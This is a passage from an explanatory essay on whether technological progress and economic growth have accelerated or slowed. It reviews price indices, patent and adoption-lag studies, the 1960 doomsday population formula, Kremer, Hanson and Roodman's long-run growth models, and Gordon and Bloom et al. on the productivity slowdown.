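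Bresnahan and Gordon also describe a thought experiment that doesn't rely on price statistics. You have $1,000 to spend from a Sears mail-order catalogue, either on 1893 goods at 1893 prices or on 1993 goods at 1993 prices. According to official indices, you would need more than ten times as much money in 1993 to live equally well. The two economists guess that most people would say three, five or seven times. If the right answer is five instead of ten, the indices overstated inflation by about 0.7% a year for a century. That would be a serious error in a growth rate of 1% or 2%, though the guess does not come from a survey.

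### Rates of improvement in particular technologies

Engineers can measure performance directly instead of using prices, for example by recording how much energy a kilogram of battery stores. Researchers have good long-run performance records for only about 30 technologies, which account for less than 15% of US patents. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) used patents to estimate improvement rates for the rest. Among the 30 measured technologies, those whose patents were more central in the network of patent citations improved faster. The study applied this relationship to 1,757 "domains", or sets of inventions that do the same job using the same body of knowledge. Together, these domains cover 97% of US patents.

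The estimates range from 1.9% a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8% a year, for a type of network-management software. A technology improving at the slower rate would take a century to become about 6.6 times better, while one improving at the faster rate would take about 19 months. An average across all technologies would therefore depend heavily on the weight given to software.

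The fastest-improving domains are mostly software, and their estimates are also among the least certain. Researchers have rarely measured software performance over long periods, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, so these estimates extrapolate a pattern from other fields. Singh and colleagues also assume that each technology improves at a constant percentage rate, with random ups and downs, so their estimates cannot show whether a particular technology has sped up.

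Progress as a whole could still accelerate if each new technology improved faster than older ones. Lienhard (1979) argued in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s* that this had happened. He calculated how many times better each of 14 technologies became in thirty years, roughly the length of an engineer's productive career. The table shows seven of them, with the equivalent yearly rates.

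| Technology | What improved | Period | Improvement in 30 years | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks | Accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.95-fold | 2.3% |
| Steam power | Fuel efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5-fold | 3.1% |
| Land transport | Speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86-fold | 2.1% |
| Refrigeration | Coldness (1 ÷ absolute temperature) | 1860–1936 | 21.5-fold | 10.8% |
| Air transport | Speed | 1884–1967 | 10.1-fold | 8.0% |
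| Liquid-fuelled rockets | Height | 1926–1957 | 807-fold | 25% |
| Computers | Speed of addition | 1945–1970 | a trillionfold | 151% |

Lienhard concluded that a technology keeps the rate of improvement it starts with. Land vehicles, for example, continued to get faster at the same 2% a year after aircraft had overtaken them. He also concluded that starting rates stayed roughly the same until about 1832 and then rose. From then on, the time newly invented technologies needed to improve by a given amount halved about every 25 years. He thought technological progress had become self-reinforcing, as companies set up research laboratories and engineers came to expect faster progress.

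One reason to doubt this is that Lienhard counted a technology only while people were strongly motivated to improve it and it had not reached its physical limits. When steam engines stopped following his curve after about 1850, he declared them "complete". This rule makes a constant rate partly true by definition.

He also compared five centuries of clocks with the first 25 years of computers, but technologies may improve faster when they are young. In the autumn of 1783, the first manned balloons went from climbing 84 feet to climbing 9,000 feet in less than two months. If we looked only at those months, ballooning would seem to have advanced faster than computing.

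Lienhard's rate for incandescent lamps conflicts with Nordhaus's figures. He gives a 6.4-fold improvement every thirty years from 1880 to 1960, but in Nordhaus's figures electric filament bulbs improved only 5.4-fold in the 107 years from 1883 to 1990. Lienhard took his rate from an earlier chart, which may have included other kinds of lamp.

According to Lienhard's trend, technologies invented in 1979 should have improved about 4.5-fold a year, and those invented in 2015 about 60-fold. Yet the fastest of the 1,757 domains that Singh and colleagues studied improves 3.3-fold a year. New technologies of the twentieth century often improved faster than clocks and steam engines, but the regular acceleration he described has not continued.

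### Breakthrough patents

Patents offer a long and detailed record of invention, but a simple count gives the telephone the same weight as a new cover for an oil lamp. Researchers often use citations from later patents to identify important inventions. They also use citations to calculate a "disruption index", and some take its decline as evidence that progress has slowed. But the US patent office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947. The first recorded citation of Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent came in 1956.

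Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, compared the words of over nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010 instead. They looked for patents that were unlike earlier ones but similar to later ones:

1. They counted the words in each patent and gave more weight to words that had been rare in patents up to that time.
2. They scored the similarity of pairs of patents from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions).
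3. They divided each patent's total similarity to patents from the next ten years by its total similarity to those from the previous five.
4. They subtracted the average score for each year, and defined breakthroughs as the patents in the top 10% overall.

Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current". The phrase counts heavily because it was rare in 1888, and many later patents used it, so Tesla's patent gets a high score. General Motors' 1990 patent for an alternating-current ignition system also resembles later patents, but it resembles earlier ones too, so it scores much lower.

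The researchers checked the method on about 250 famous patents. On average, it ranked these above 74% of all patents, while ranking by citations put them above 54%. After they adjusted for differences between years, the gap was much smaller, at 78% against 75%. The method also made some bad mistakes, placing pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

The number of breakthroughs per person rose in three waves:

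- *1870 to 1880:* the telephone, electric lighting and better railways.
- *1920 to 1935:* chemicals and plastics.
- *1985 to the end of the data:* computing, telecommunications and genetics.

By contrast, the number of patents per person was almost flat from 1870 to 1930. Kelly and colleagues also found that when their index was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation), productivity grew 0.5 to 2 percentage points a year faster over the next decade. This association supports the idea that the index measures something real, but it doesn't prove that the breakthroughs caused the growth.

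The waves are better evidence of when important inventions clustered than of how fast technology was improving. Subtracting each year's average removes the effects of changing language and badly scanned documents. But if all patents became twice as important at once, the subtraction would remove much of that change too. The latest wave may also partly reflect software being patented more often, since many similar patents make the early ones look influential.

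### The lag between invention and use

An invention can take decades to reach the people it could help. An inventor patented the basic air conditioner in 1906, cinemas began installing it in 1922, and room units reached a mass market only in the early 1950s.

Comin and Hobijn estimated such lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries. They rarely had records of a technology's first use, so they inferred when it arrived from how its use grew afterwards. Use tends to grow quickly at first and then more slowly, so a technology whose growth is still slowing sharply probably arrived recently. They estimated that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent.

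The average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption was 47 years, or 45 in the version that Comin and Hobijn (2010) published. Ships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. This pattern was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology.

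The estimates are rough. Comin and Hobijn discarded nearly a third of them for implying that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before anyone invented it.

Shorter adoption lags can make progress seem faster even if invention doesn't speed up. Suppose people adopt one invention 50 years after it appears. A second invention appears ten years after the first, and people adopt it after 45.7 years. The two come into use only 5.7 years apart, so to users, new technologies arrive 1.75 times as fast as inventors produce them. Shorter lags can also raise TFP growth, because it depends on the technologies people use. The effect has to end, since a lag can't fall below zero.

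Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies and added newer ones. Average lags fell from 117 years for mechanical spindles (invented in 1779) to 39 for cars (1885), 14 for personal computers (1973) and 2 for 4G mobile networks (2009). Exceptions included solar power, which took 56 years, and electric cars, which took 37, counting from a 1973 General Motors prototype.

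The newest figures exaggerate the trend. The data end in 2023, so they cannot show a thirty-year lag for a technology from 2009. For mobile networks, the study also measured how many people lived within range of a signal, not how many used it, and phone companies could often build on their earlier networks. But neither problem explains the shorter lags for cars or personal computers, which have existed long enough for slow adoption to appear in the data. The evidence that lags have shortened over two centuries is therefore good, but the size of the recent change is uncertain.

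A country can also adopt a technology early without using it widely. Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use a typical technology about half as intensively as rich ones.

### What would each measure show if progress doubled in speed?

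Suppose every technology begins to improve at twice its previous percentage rate, while people take as long as before to adopt inventions. The starting figures in the table are only illustrations.

| Measure | Before | After | What could hide or imitate the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | Grows 1% a year | Grows about 2% a year, once people use the new technologies | Booms and recessions, or errors in capital and prices |
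| Price of one service, such as light | Halves every 20 years | Halves every 10 years | A switch to a different kind of device |
| Official price indices | Understate progress | Probably understate it by more | Late entry of new goods |
| Performance of one technology | Doubles every 10 years | Doubles every 5 years | Physical limits, or a change in what engineers try to improve |
| Breakthrough patents | 1,000 a year | 2,000 if breakthroughs become more frequent, but perhaps still 1,000 if all patents become more important together | Changes in patenting habits, and a ten-year wait for later patents |
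| Adoption lag | 40 years | 40 years | Lags can shorten without any faster invention |

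## Has growth sped up over thousands of years?

There are no patents or productivity statistics from the ancient world, so researchers rely mostly on population estimates to judge how fast technology improved before about 1800. Better tools and crops let the world feed more people, and world population grew at a rising percentage rate until the 1960s. Researchers still disagree about whether this was one smooth acceleration or a few separate jumps, and the two views lead to different forecasts.

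### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a paper titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. They had collected 24 estimates of world population over the past 2,000 years and found that a short formula matched them:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until November 2026. Population doubles each time the remaining years halve, so the curve is a hyperbola, like those Korotayev fitted to lists of milestones. Under the formula, population should take about 64 years to double from 1900, when 127 years were left, and about 34 years from 1960. The formula gives an infinite population on 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years.

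The exact date was partly a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) points out. The reasoning was more serious. Fruit flies in a jar compete for food and eventually stop multiplying. But the argument, as Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) explains it, was that people get better at cooperating as their numbers grow, so a larger population grows faster.

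The table compares the formula with the estimates up to 1990 in Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and with more recent figures.

| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1000 | 187 million | 265 million |
| 1500 | 362 million | 425 million |
| 1800 | 833 million | 900 million |
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
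| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | about 6 billion |
| 2024 | 63 billion | 8.2 billion |

The formula typically differed from the paper's own 24 estimates by about 7%, so the bigger gaps in the early rows come mostly from disagreement about the size of ancient populations.

Population fell behind the formula in about 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* puts it still slightly ahead in 1994. But the growth rate had fallen below the formula's about twenty years earlier. The formula's yearly growth rate is roughly 1 divided by the years left until 2026, which is 1.5% in 1960, 1.9% in 1974 and 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth averaged 2.0% in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 1.8% in the 1980s. Population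 stayed ahead of the formula for two more decades because it had already built up a lead. Anyone who watched only the population level would have thought the acceleration was continuing long after it had stopped.

The cause was falling birth rates. The 1960 paper had recommended halving the birth rate to avert doomsday, and the rate has since fallen by slightly more than half without any world authority arranging it. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". When the predicted doomsday date passed last month, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

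### Why growth might be proportional to population

Von Foerster and his colleagues were engineers and had no economic theory to explain their curve. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one in his 1993 paper by combining two simple ideas.

The first comes from Thomas Malthus. Land is limited, so as population rises, each extra worker produces less. If people have more surviving children when they are well fed and fewer when they are hungry, population settles at the size where income per person is just enough to keep it steady. Better technology then leads to more people, and income ends up where it started. In symbols, where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is labour's share of output,

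income per person = A ÷ p^(1−α).

If income always returns to the same level, p^(1−α) must rise in proportion to A. Kremer suggests that land's share, 1 − α, might be about a third. In that case, doubling A allows eight times as many people, and for small changes population grows three times as fast as technology.

*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tested this part of the theory by comparing countries before the industrial era. Places with better technology and land had denser populations but were not noticeably richer.

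Kremer's second idea is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand people use it or a million, so twice as many people produce twice as many ideas that everyone can use. If g is the rate of invention per person,

growth rate of technology = g × p.

Putting the two together,

growth rate of population = g × p ÷ (1 − α).

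So the percentage growth rate is proportional to population. When there are twice as many people, the rate is twice as high, and population follows von Foerster's hyperbola. If technology instead improved at a constant percentage rate whatever the population, population would grow exponentially.

Kremer tested this on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. He found that each billion people added about 0.52 percentage points to yearly population growth, and that the line relating the two passed almost exactly through zero, as the theory requires. His estimate implies a hyperbola in which population equals 191 billion divided by the years left until the curve reaches infinity, close to the 179 billion estimated in 1960. The hyperbola also gives doubling times that we can compare with the actual ones.

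| Doubling | Kremer's relation | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 billion | 95 years | about 110 years |
| 2 to 4 billion | 48 years | about 44 years |
| 4 to 8 billion | 24 years | about 48 years |

We can also use the Malthusian link to convert population growth into a very rough rate of technological progress. Between AD 1 and 1500, population grew about 0.06% a year. If land received a third of income, this implies that technology improved about 0.02% a year. If TFP now grows 1% a year, technology improves about as much in one year as it did in 50 years then.

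### Regions that the sea cut off

Kremer's most original test uses a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC the ice caps melted and the sea flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. These regions then had almost no contact until about 1500. If they began with similar technology and similar numbers of people per square kilometre, the larger ones had more potential inventors, so their technology should have advanced faster.

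| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | Density Kremer's model predicts | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by assumption) | The most advanced of the five |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 | Farming, cities, calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and polished stone tools |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 | Hunting and gathering, without boomerangs, spear-throwers or bone tools |
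| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | – | The last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. Kremer calculates that if size made no difference, the chance of this match would be 1 in 24 for the four regions that still had people, or 1 in 120 counting Flinders Island. Archaeologists have found bone tools from an earlier period in Tasmania, so Tasmanians must have lost some technology.

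The model predicts the order of the regions better than their actual densities. It matches the Old World's density in 1500 only if population raises growth about six times as strongly as in Kremer's historical estimates, and even then it predicts only a sixth of the actual density of the Americas. Kremer suggests several possible reasons, such as that the population estimate for 10,000 BC may be too low. The comparison also covers only five regions, which differed in more than size. The Old World had many more animals and crops suitable for farming, which could explain much of its lead whether or not it had more inventors.

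### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the acceleration came in bursts. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) models the history of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces, as three periods of exponential growth, each with a much shorter doubling time than the one before. The figures below are from his May 2000 revision.

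| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of world product while dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The 6.3 years in the last row is the doubling time that world product would eventually reach in Hanson's preferred model. When he wrote, it was actually doubling about every 15 years. In this model, the industrial transition is a slow blend of the old and new modes, and it was still under way at the time.

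Hanson suggests that faster growth didn't start earlier because a new growth mode may need a minimum scale, such as a certain density of people or level of technology. A new mode can also exist for a long time as a small, fast-growing part of a slow economy. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. When the fast-growing part gets big enough, the whole economy starts to grow at its pace.

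Farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Hanson calculates that if the next mode brings a similar jump, world product would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Even at 2.3 weeks, it would double about as many times in one year as in 340 years at the 15-year pace. To estimate when the next transition would come, he assumes that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. Depending on which past mode he uses and how he counts, his estimates are 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120. In a later IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he suggests that human-level machine intelligence could start the transition.

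The forecast of a doubling time in weeks depends on which of Hanson's models you use. He also fitted a simple sum of four exponentials, which describes the data almost as well as his preferred model. It splits the industrial transition into two smaller steps and puts the next doubling time anywhere between about three weeks and four years. It also did better when he tested the models using only data up to 1900. World product grew 37-fold in the twentieth century, while the sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth and his preferred model predicted 22-fold. The argument is a reason to take another jump seriously, but with only two or three past transitions to learn from, it gives hardly any information about the jump's size or date.

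### Roodman's model

David Roodman, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), returned to the smooth curve but added continual random shocks. Roodman (2020) modeled world product since 10,000 BC this way. A plague or a golden age changes the level from which later growth starts, so the model produces a range of possible histories and futures, with a probability for each.

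Roodman estimated that the growth rate rises with world product to the power of about 0.55. If the power were 0, growth would be exponential. At 0.55, the growth rate rises about 46% each time the economy doubles, and the modeled economy reaches infinite size on a finite date. The model gives a 50% chance that this happens by 2047, according to a reader's comment on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his summary of the work. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson reports a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing at least 30% a year by 2043.

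Most of the historical data lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. This fit is too close, because only about a fifth of the data should fall in that band if the model is well calibrated. The model may allow for too much randomness, or the data may be smoother than real history because historians filled the gaps with steady trends.

The model fits the recent past less well. Roodman found that growth was surprisingly fast by the model's standards in the nineteenth century and has been surprisingly steady in recent decades. If we ignore the random shocks, the time left until infinity is 1 ÷ (0.55 × growth rate). At the world economy's actual growth rate of about 3%, that is about 60 years. For the model to reach infinity in 2047, growth would have had to be between 6% and 7% in 2020. The 2047 forecast therefore assumes that the world economy was about to return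 to a trend it had left decades before, which it has not done so far.

Roodman does not expect infinite output. He thinks many futures are possible, including an implosion in which growth destroys its own environment or AI development goes badly wrong, but he considers a mixture of expansion and damage more likely than either extreme. He argues in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that earlier slowdowns all ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, and that nobody can be sure whether the current one will end the same way.

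### A smooth curve or a few steps?

Much of the evidence for a smooth curve consists of rough estimates. What We Owe the Future's review of the sources, *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), found only two attempts to estimate long-run world economic growth with methods close to best practice. It also shows that the sources overlap. The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose figures many researchers use, took much of his pre-1500 population data from the 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones that Kremer also used.

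The figures for world product are not independent either. Hanson used a series from DeLong (1998), who had Maddison's estimates of income per person only from 1820 onwards. For earlier periods, DeLong estimated income per person from population growth, using a relation between the two that held in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. His figure for world product in 3000 BC therefore depends mostly on estimates of population.

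Those population estimates can differ widely. Kremer's main source puts the world's population in 4000 BC at 7 million, while Edward Deevey's estimate, which Kremer also lists, is 86.5 million. By the first estimate, population grew about 0.08% a year over the next four thousand years. By the second, it grew about 0.01% a year, much more slowly than in the four thousand years before 4000 BC.

Kremer repeated his test on Deevey's data and got almost exactly the same result, 0.52 percentage points of growth per billion people. He took this as a sign that the result was robust. But the two sources' figures for 4000 BC differ twelvefold, so the results can match only if that date hardly affects them. Modern growth rates are so much larger than ancient ones that they almost entirely determine the slope of the line. When Kremer gave less weight to the short modern periods, the relation survived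 but explained less of the variation.

The next table uses Kremer's own population figures. The last column applies his estimate of 0.52 points per billion to the population at the start and end of each period.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth that Kremer's relation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BC | 0.009% | 0.002–0.004% |
| 4000–1000 BC | 0.07% | 0.004–0.03% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 0.12% | 0.03–0.09% |
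| AD 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.09–0.14% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.09% | 0.14–0.22% |
| 1500–1800 | 0.25% | 0.22–0.47% |
| 1800–1900 | 0.59% | 0.47–0.85% |
| 1900–1950 | 0.87% | 0.85–1.3% |
| 1950–1990 | 1.9% | 1.3–2.8% |

Growth was faster than predicted before AD 1 and slower between AD 1 and 1500. In the first millennium AD it fell to about a third of its previous rate, even though the world had more than three times as many people as in 1000 BC. This looks more like a jump after farming spread, followed by a long, uneven plateau, than a steady acceleration. After 1500 the relation fits well, and growth rose gradually over several centuries.

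Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that a few changes in growth rate, around the agricultural and industrial revolutions, explain the record as well as continuous acceleration does. He rejected the claim that growth has been proportional to the size of the economy. According to *Nautilus*, the economist Javier Birchenall makes a related point in a *Science* essay. Someone in 200 BC who extrapolated the population trend since the start of farming would have expected today's population by about the year 1000.

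Roodman replied to Garfinkel that strict proportionality doesn't matter much. Any power above 0 still gives growth that speeds up and reaches infinity, and his own estimate of 0.55 is well above 0. This is a good answer to the objection about proportionality, but not to the argument that growth rates rose in steps. If growth rates jump twice in ten thousand years, a smooth curve fitted to the whole period will also have a power above 0, even if growth didn't accelerate between the jumps.

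Kremer objects that a theory of steps explains less than his own. His theory explains why growth should speed up and roughly when, while a theory of steps usually needs a separate explanation for each one. He also thinks it odd to treat all of history before the industrial revolution as stagnation when it produced the wheel, the plough and the compass. But a feedback loop and occasional jumps can both be real. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Jones (1999) built a model with a similar loop between people and ideas, and needed extra shocks to match the historical record. The most important change in his simulations was a rise in the share of output that went to inventors.

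Even if past growth came in steps, it won't necessarily stay steady in future. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, points out in *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* that if growth came in separate modes, another, faster one may be possible. The two views differ mainly on what counts as normal. If growth follows a smooth curve, the steady growth of recent decades is a departure from the trend, and growth might return to that trend. If growth comes in steps, we should expect it to stay steady until something new interrupts it, and we can't use the curve to predict when that will happen.

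### When richer people stopped having more children

Both sides have to explain why the acceleration ended. Scott Alexander's *1960* (2019) charted how long the world economy took to double at different points in history. The doubling times shrank along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century, but they stopped following it in about 1960.

Kremer's theory can explain this. As technology improves faster, population eventually can't keep up, and people get richer. At low incomes, richer families have more surviving children. At high incomes they have fewer, partly because parents give up more in wages to raise children and spend more on educating each child. This change, called the demographic transition, breaks the loop between ideas and people. Ideas still make the world richer, but wealth no longer produces more inventors through higher birth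 rates.

What happens next depends on the idea production function, an equation that gives the growth of technology from the amount of research effort and the level of technology already reached. Kremer considers a general version that the economist Charles Jones proposed:

yearly gain in technology = g × p^ψ × A^φ

Here φ measures how much existing technology helps people find more of it. If φ is 1, a constant population improves technology at a constant percentage rate. If φ is below 1, the rate for a constant population falls towards zero, and steady growth requires a growing population. Kremer estimated φ at 0.4 and ψ at 1.2, using both modern growth and the long-run record. With those values, population growth of 1% a year supports technological growth of 2% a year. The same equation can therefore produce hyperbolic growth in the past, followed by exponential growth if population grows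 at a steady rate, or a slowdown if it stops growing.

A reader commenting on the post *Hyperbolic growth* argues that the growth rate may already have peaked. The world economy grew about 6% a year around 1965 and has doubled three times since, but now grows about 3.5% a year. By Roodman's estimate, three doublings should have roughly tripled the growth rate, to nearly 19%.

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, accepts that the demographic transition explains the end of the acceleration, but argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that AI could restart it. He notes that income per person in the richest economies has grown about 2% a year since 1900 with no sign of speeding up. But if AI systems could do research, a richer world could build more of them, which would restore the feedback loop between output and ideas without anyone having more children. The long-run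 record supports this argument only indirectly, because it is evidence that such a loop once drove growth but not that AI can take the place of additional people.

### Do modern statistics show a new acceleration?

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) looked in economic data for signs of a new acceleration in growth. He considered the theory that improvements in computing and AI will at some point make economic growth rise rapidly and keep rising. The theory depends on computers being good substitutes for workers and other inputs. If they are, businesses will respond to cheaper computing by using much more of it, until machines do nearly all the work and growth no longer depends on the supply of labour. Otherwise, whatever computers can't do will limit growth.

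Nordhaus listed six signs that should appear as such a change approached:

- Capital can easily replace labour.
- Productivity growth is rising.
- A rising share of income goes to the owners of capital, eventually approaching 100%.
- The amount of capital per unit of output is rising, perhaps faster and faster.
- Computers and software are a rising share of all capital.
- More productivity growth is missing from the official statistics.

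He concluded that the singularity was not near. For instance, productivity growth was slowing. A reader discussing the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, counted two tests in which the trend was toward a singularity but would take more than a century to reach it. The reader said the other tests failed.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates this exercise every month. It keeps three of the six signs (productivity growth, capital's share of income, and the share of capital made up of computers and software). It drops two because they are hard to measure, and drops the ratio of capital to output because a boom driven by machines could eventually push it down instead of up. It adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for twelve indicators in all. As of 1 July 2026 the lab saw "no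 decisive evidence of transformation".

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; TFP growth; labour productivity growth; energy consumption; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
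| Contradictory | None |

An indicator can count as "strong" evidence just by continuing to rise at its old pace. For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, then compares recent figures with what would be likely if the trend had gone flat in 2010. The lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends. The three indicators that measure growth in output and productivity directly are all rated neutral.

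## Has progress slowed since the middle of the twentieth century?

In percentage terms, American productivity has grown more slowly since about 1970 than in the fifty years before, even though research increased steeply. Economists disagree about whether good ideas have become harder to find or something else stops them from raising productivity. Some also doubt that steady percentage growth was ever the right thing to expect.

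### Gordon's explanation

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon estimated that American output per hour of work grew about 1.5% a year from 1890 to 1920, 2.8% from 1920 to 1970, and 1.6% from 1970 to 2014. His measure of TFP, which also leaves out the gains from a better-educated workforce, slowed even more. The last column of the table converts his figures into years of progress at the 1920–70 rate.

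| Period | TFP growth per year | Years of progress per calendar decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% | 10 |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% | 3.0 |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% | 5.4 |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% | 2.1 |

By this measure, the 44 years after 1970 held about 15 years of progress.

Gordon argues that progress slowed because a handful of inventions from the late nineteenth century, including electric power, the internal combustion engine and running water, changed almost every part of life, and much of this change could happen only once. In 1885 a typical housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying water. Running water eliminated that work, a gain that could not be repeated. Travel went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet airliner by 1958, and airliners have hardly got faster since. Computers and the internet mostly changed entertainment, communication and the handling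 of information, which make up a smaller part of the economy. They raised productivity growth for about ten years from the mid-1990s, as offices and shops reorganised around them, and then growth fell back.

One objection is that official statistics miss the value of free digital services. Gordon replies that they missed even more in the earlier period, when electric light and antibiotics arrived.

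Growth has recovered a little since he wrote. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, and about 1.8% a year from late 2019 to the middle of 2025. That is still well below the rate of 1920 to 1970. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's ratings from July 2026 were neutral on productivity growth, which doesn't suggest a decisive change since then.

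In *Is the Rate of Scientific Progress Slowing Down?* (2019), Tyler Cowen and Ben Southwood reviewed many indicators besides productivity. They found support for a slowdown in measures including GDP growth, patents, crop yields, life expectancy and Moore's law. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of measures suggests, because some of them overlap. Slower TFP growth, for instance, also slows GDP growth. The review also mixes measures of total progress with measures of progress per researcher. These can move in opposite directions, and the best-known evidence in this debate is about progress per researcher.

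### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as the rate of technological improvement divided by the number of effective researchers producing it:

research productivity = percentage growth in technology ÷ effective researchers.

The number of effective researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker. This measure includes laboratories and equipment as well as people, and rising salaries don't count as extra research. If 1,000 researchers used to produce 2% growth a year and it now takes 2,000, research productivity has halved, even though technology is improving as fast as before.

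Figures for the whole economy alone can't show that ideas are getting harder to find. If researchers spread out over more and more products, the number working on each might stay the same, and each might keep improving at the same pace. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied particular industries.

| What improved | Period | Growth in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
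| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Maize yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| TFP of the US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

The chip figures are the easiest to interpret. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

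The results for crops depend on what counts as relevant research. The figures in the table include only work on better seeds. If work on pests, weeds and diseases is also included, research effort on maize rose about fivefold and research productivity fell 12-fold. By this broader measure, research productivity for cotton rose by about two thirds, an exception to the general pattern.

The trend in medicine is less regular. Research productivity in drug discovery fell about 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered. For cancer, the researchers divided the years of life saved per 100,000 people by the number of published clinical trials. This ratio fell from more than eight in the mid-1980s to just over one by 2006. But it had risen substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so the measured trend depends on the starting date.

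For the economy as a whole, research productivity fell about 5% a year, halving roughly every 13 years. The United States would therefore have to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep total factor productivity growing at the same percentage rate.

The long-run total is less certain than the chip figures. Jones and colleagues point out that formal R&D spending covers only part of the work that goes into innovation, and that records from before the Second World War are usually missing. If inventors who once worked alone later joined company laboratories, recorded research would rise by more than actual research.

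### The idea production function

Bloom and colleagues use this version of the idea production function:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

- *A* is the level of technology, such as TFP or the number of transistors on a chip.
- *S* is the number of effective researchers.
- *α* is a constant that sets the overall scale.
- *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add. If it is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much growth. If it is 0.5, they produce only about 1.4 times as much, because some duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".
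- *β* (beta) measures how much harder further improvement gets as technology advances. If it is 0, researchers find each new 1% improvement as easily as the last. If it is above 0, they have used up the easier ideas, as people might catch the easiest fish in a pond first. Economists call this "fishing out".

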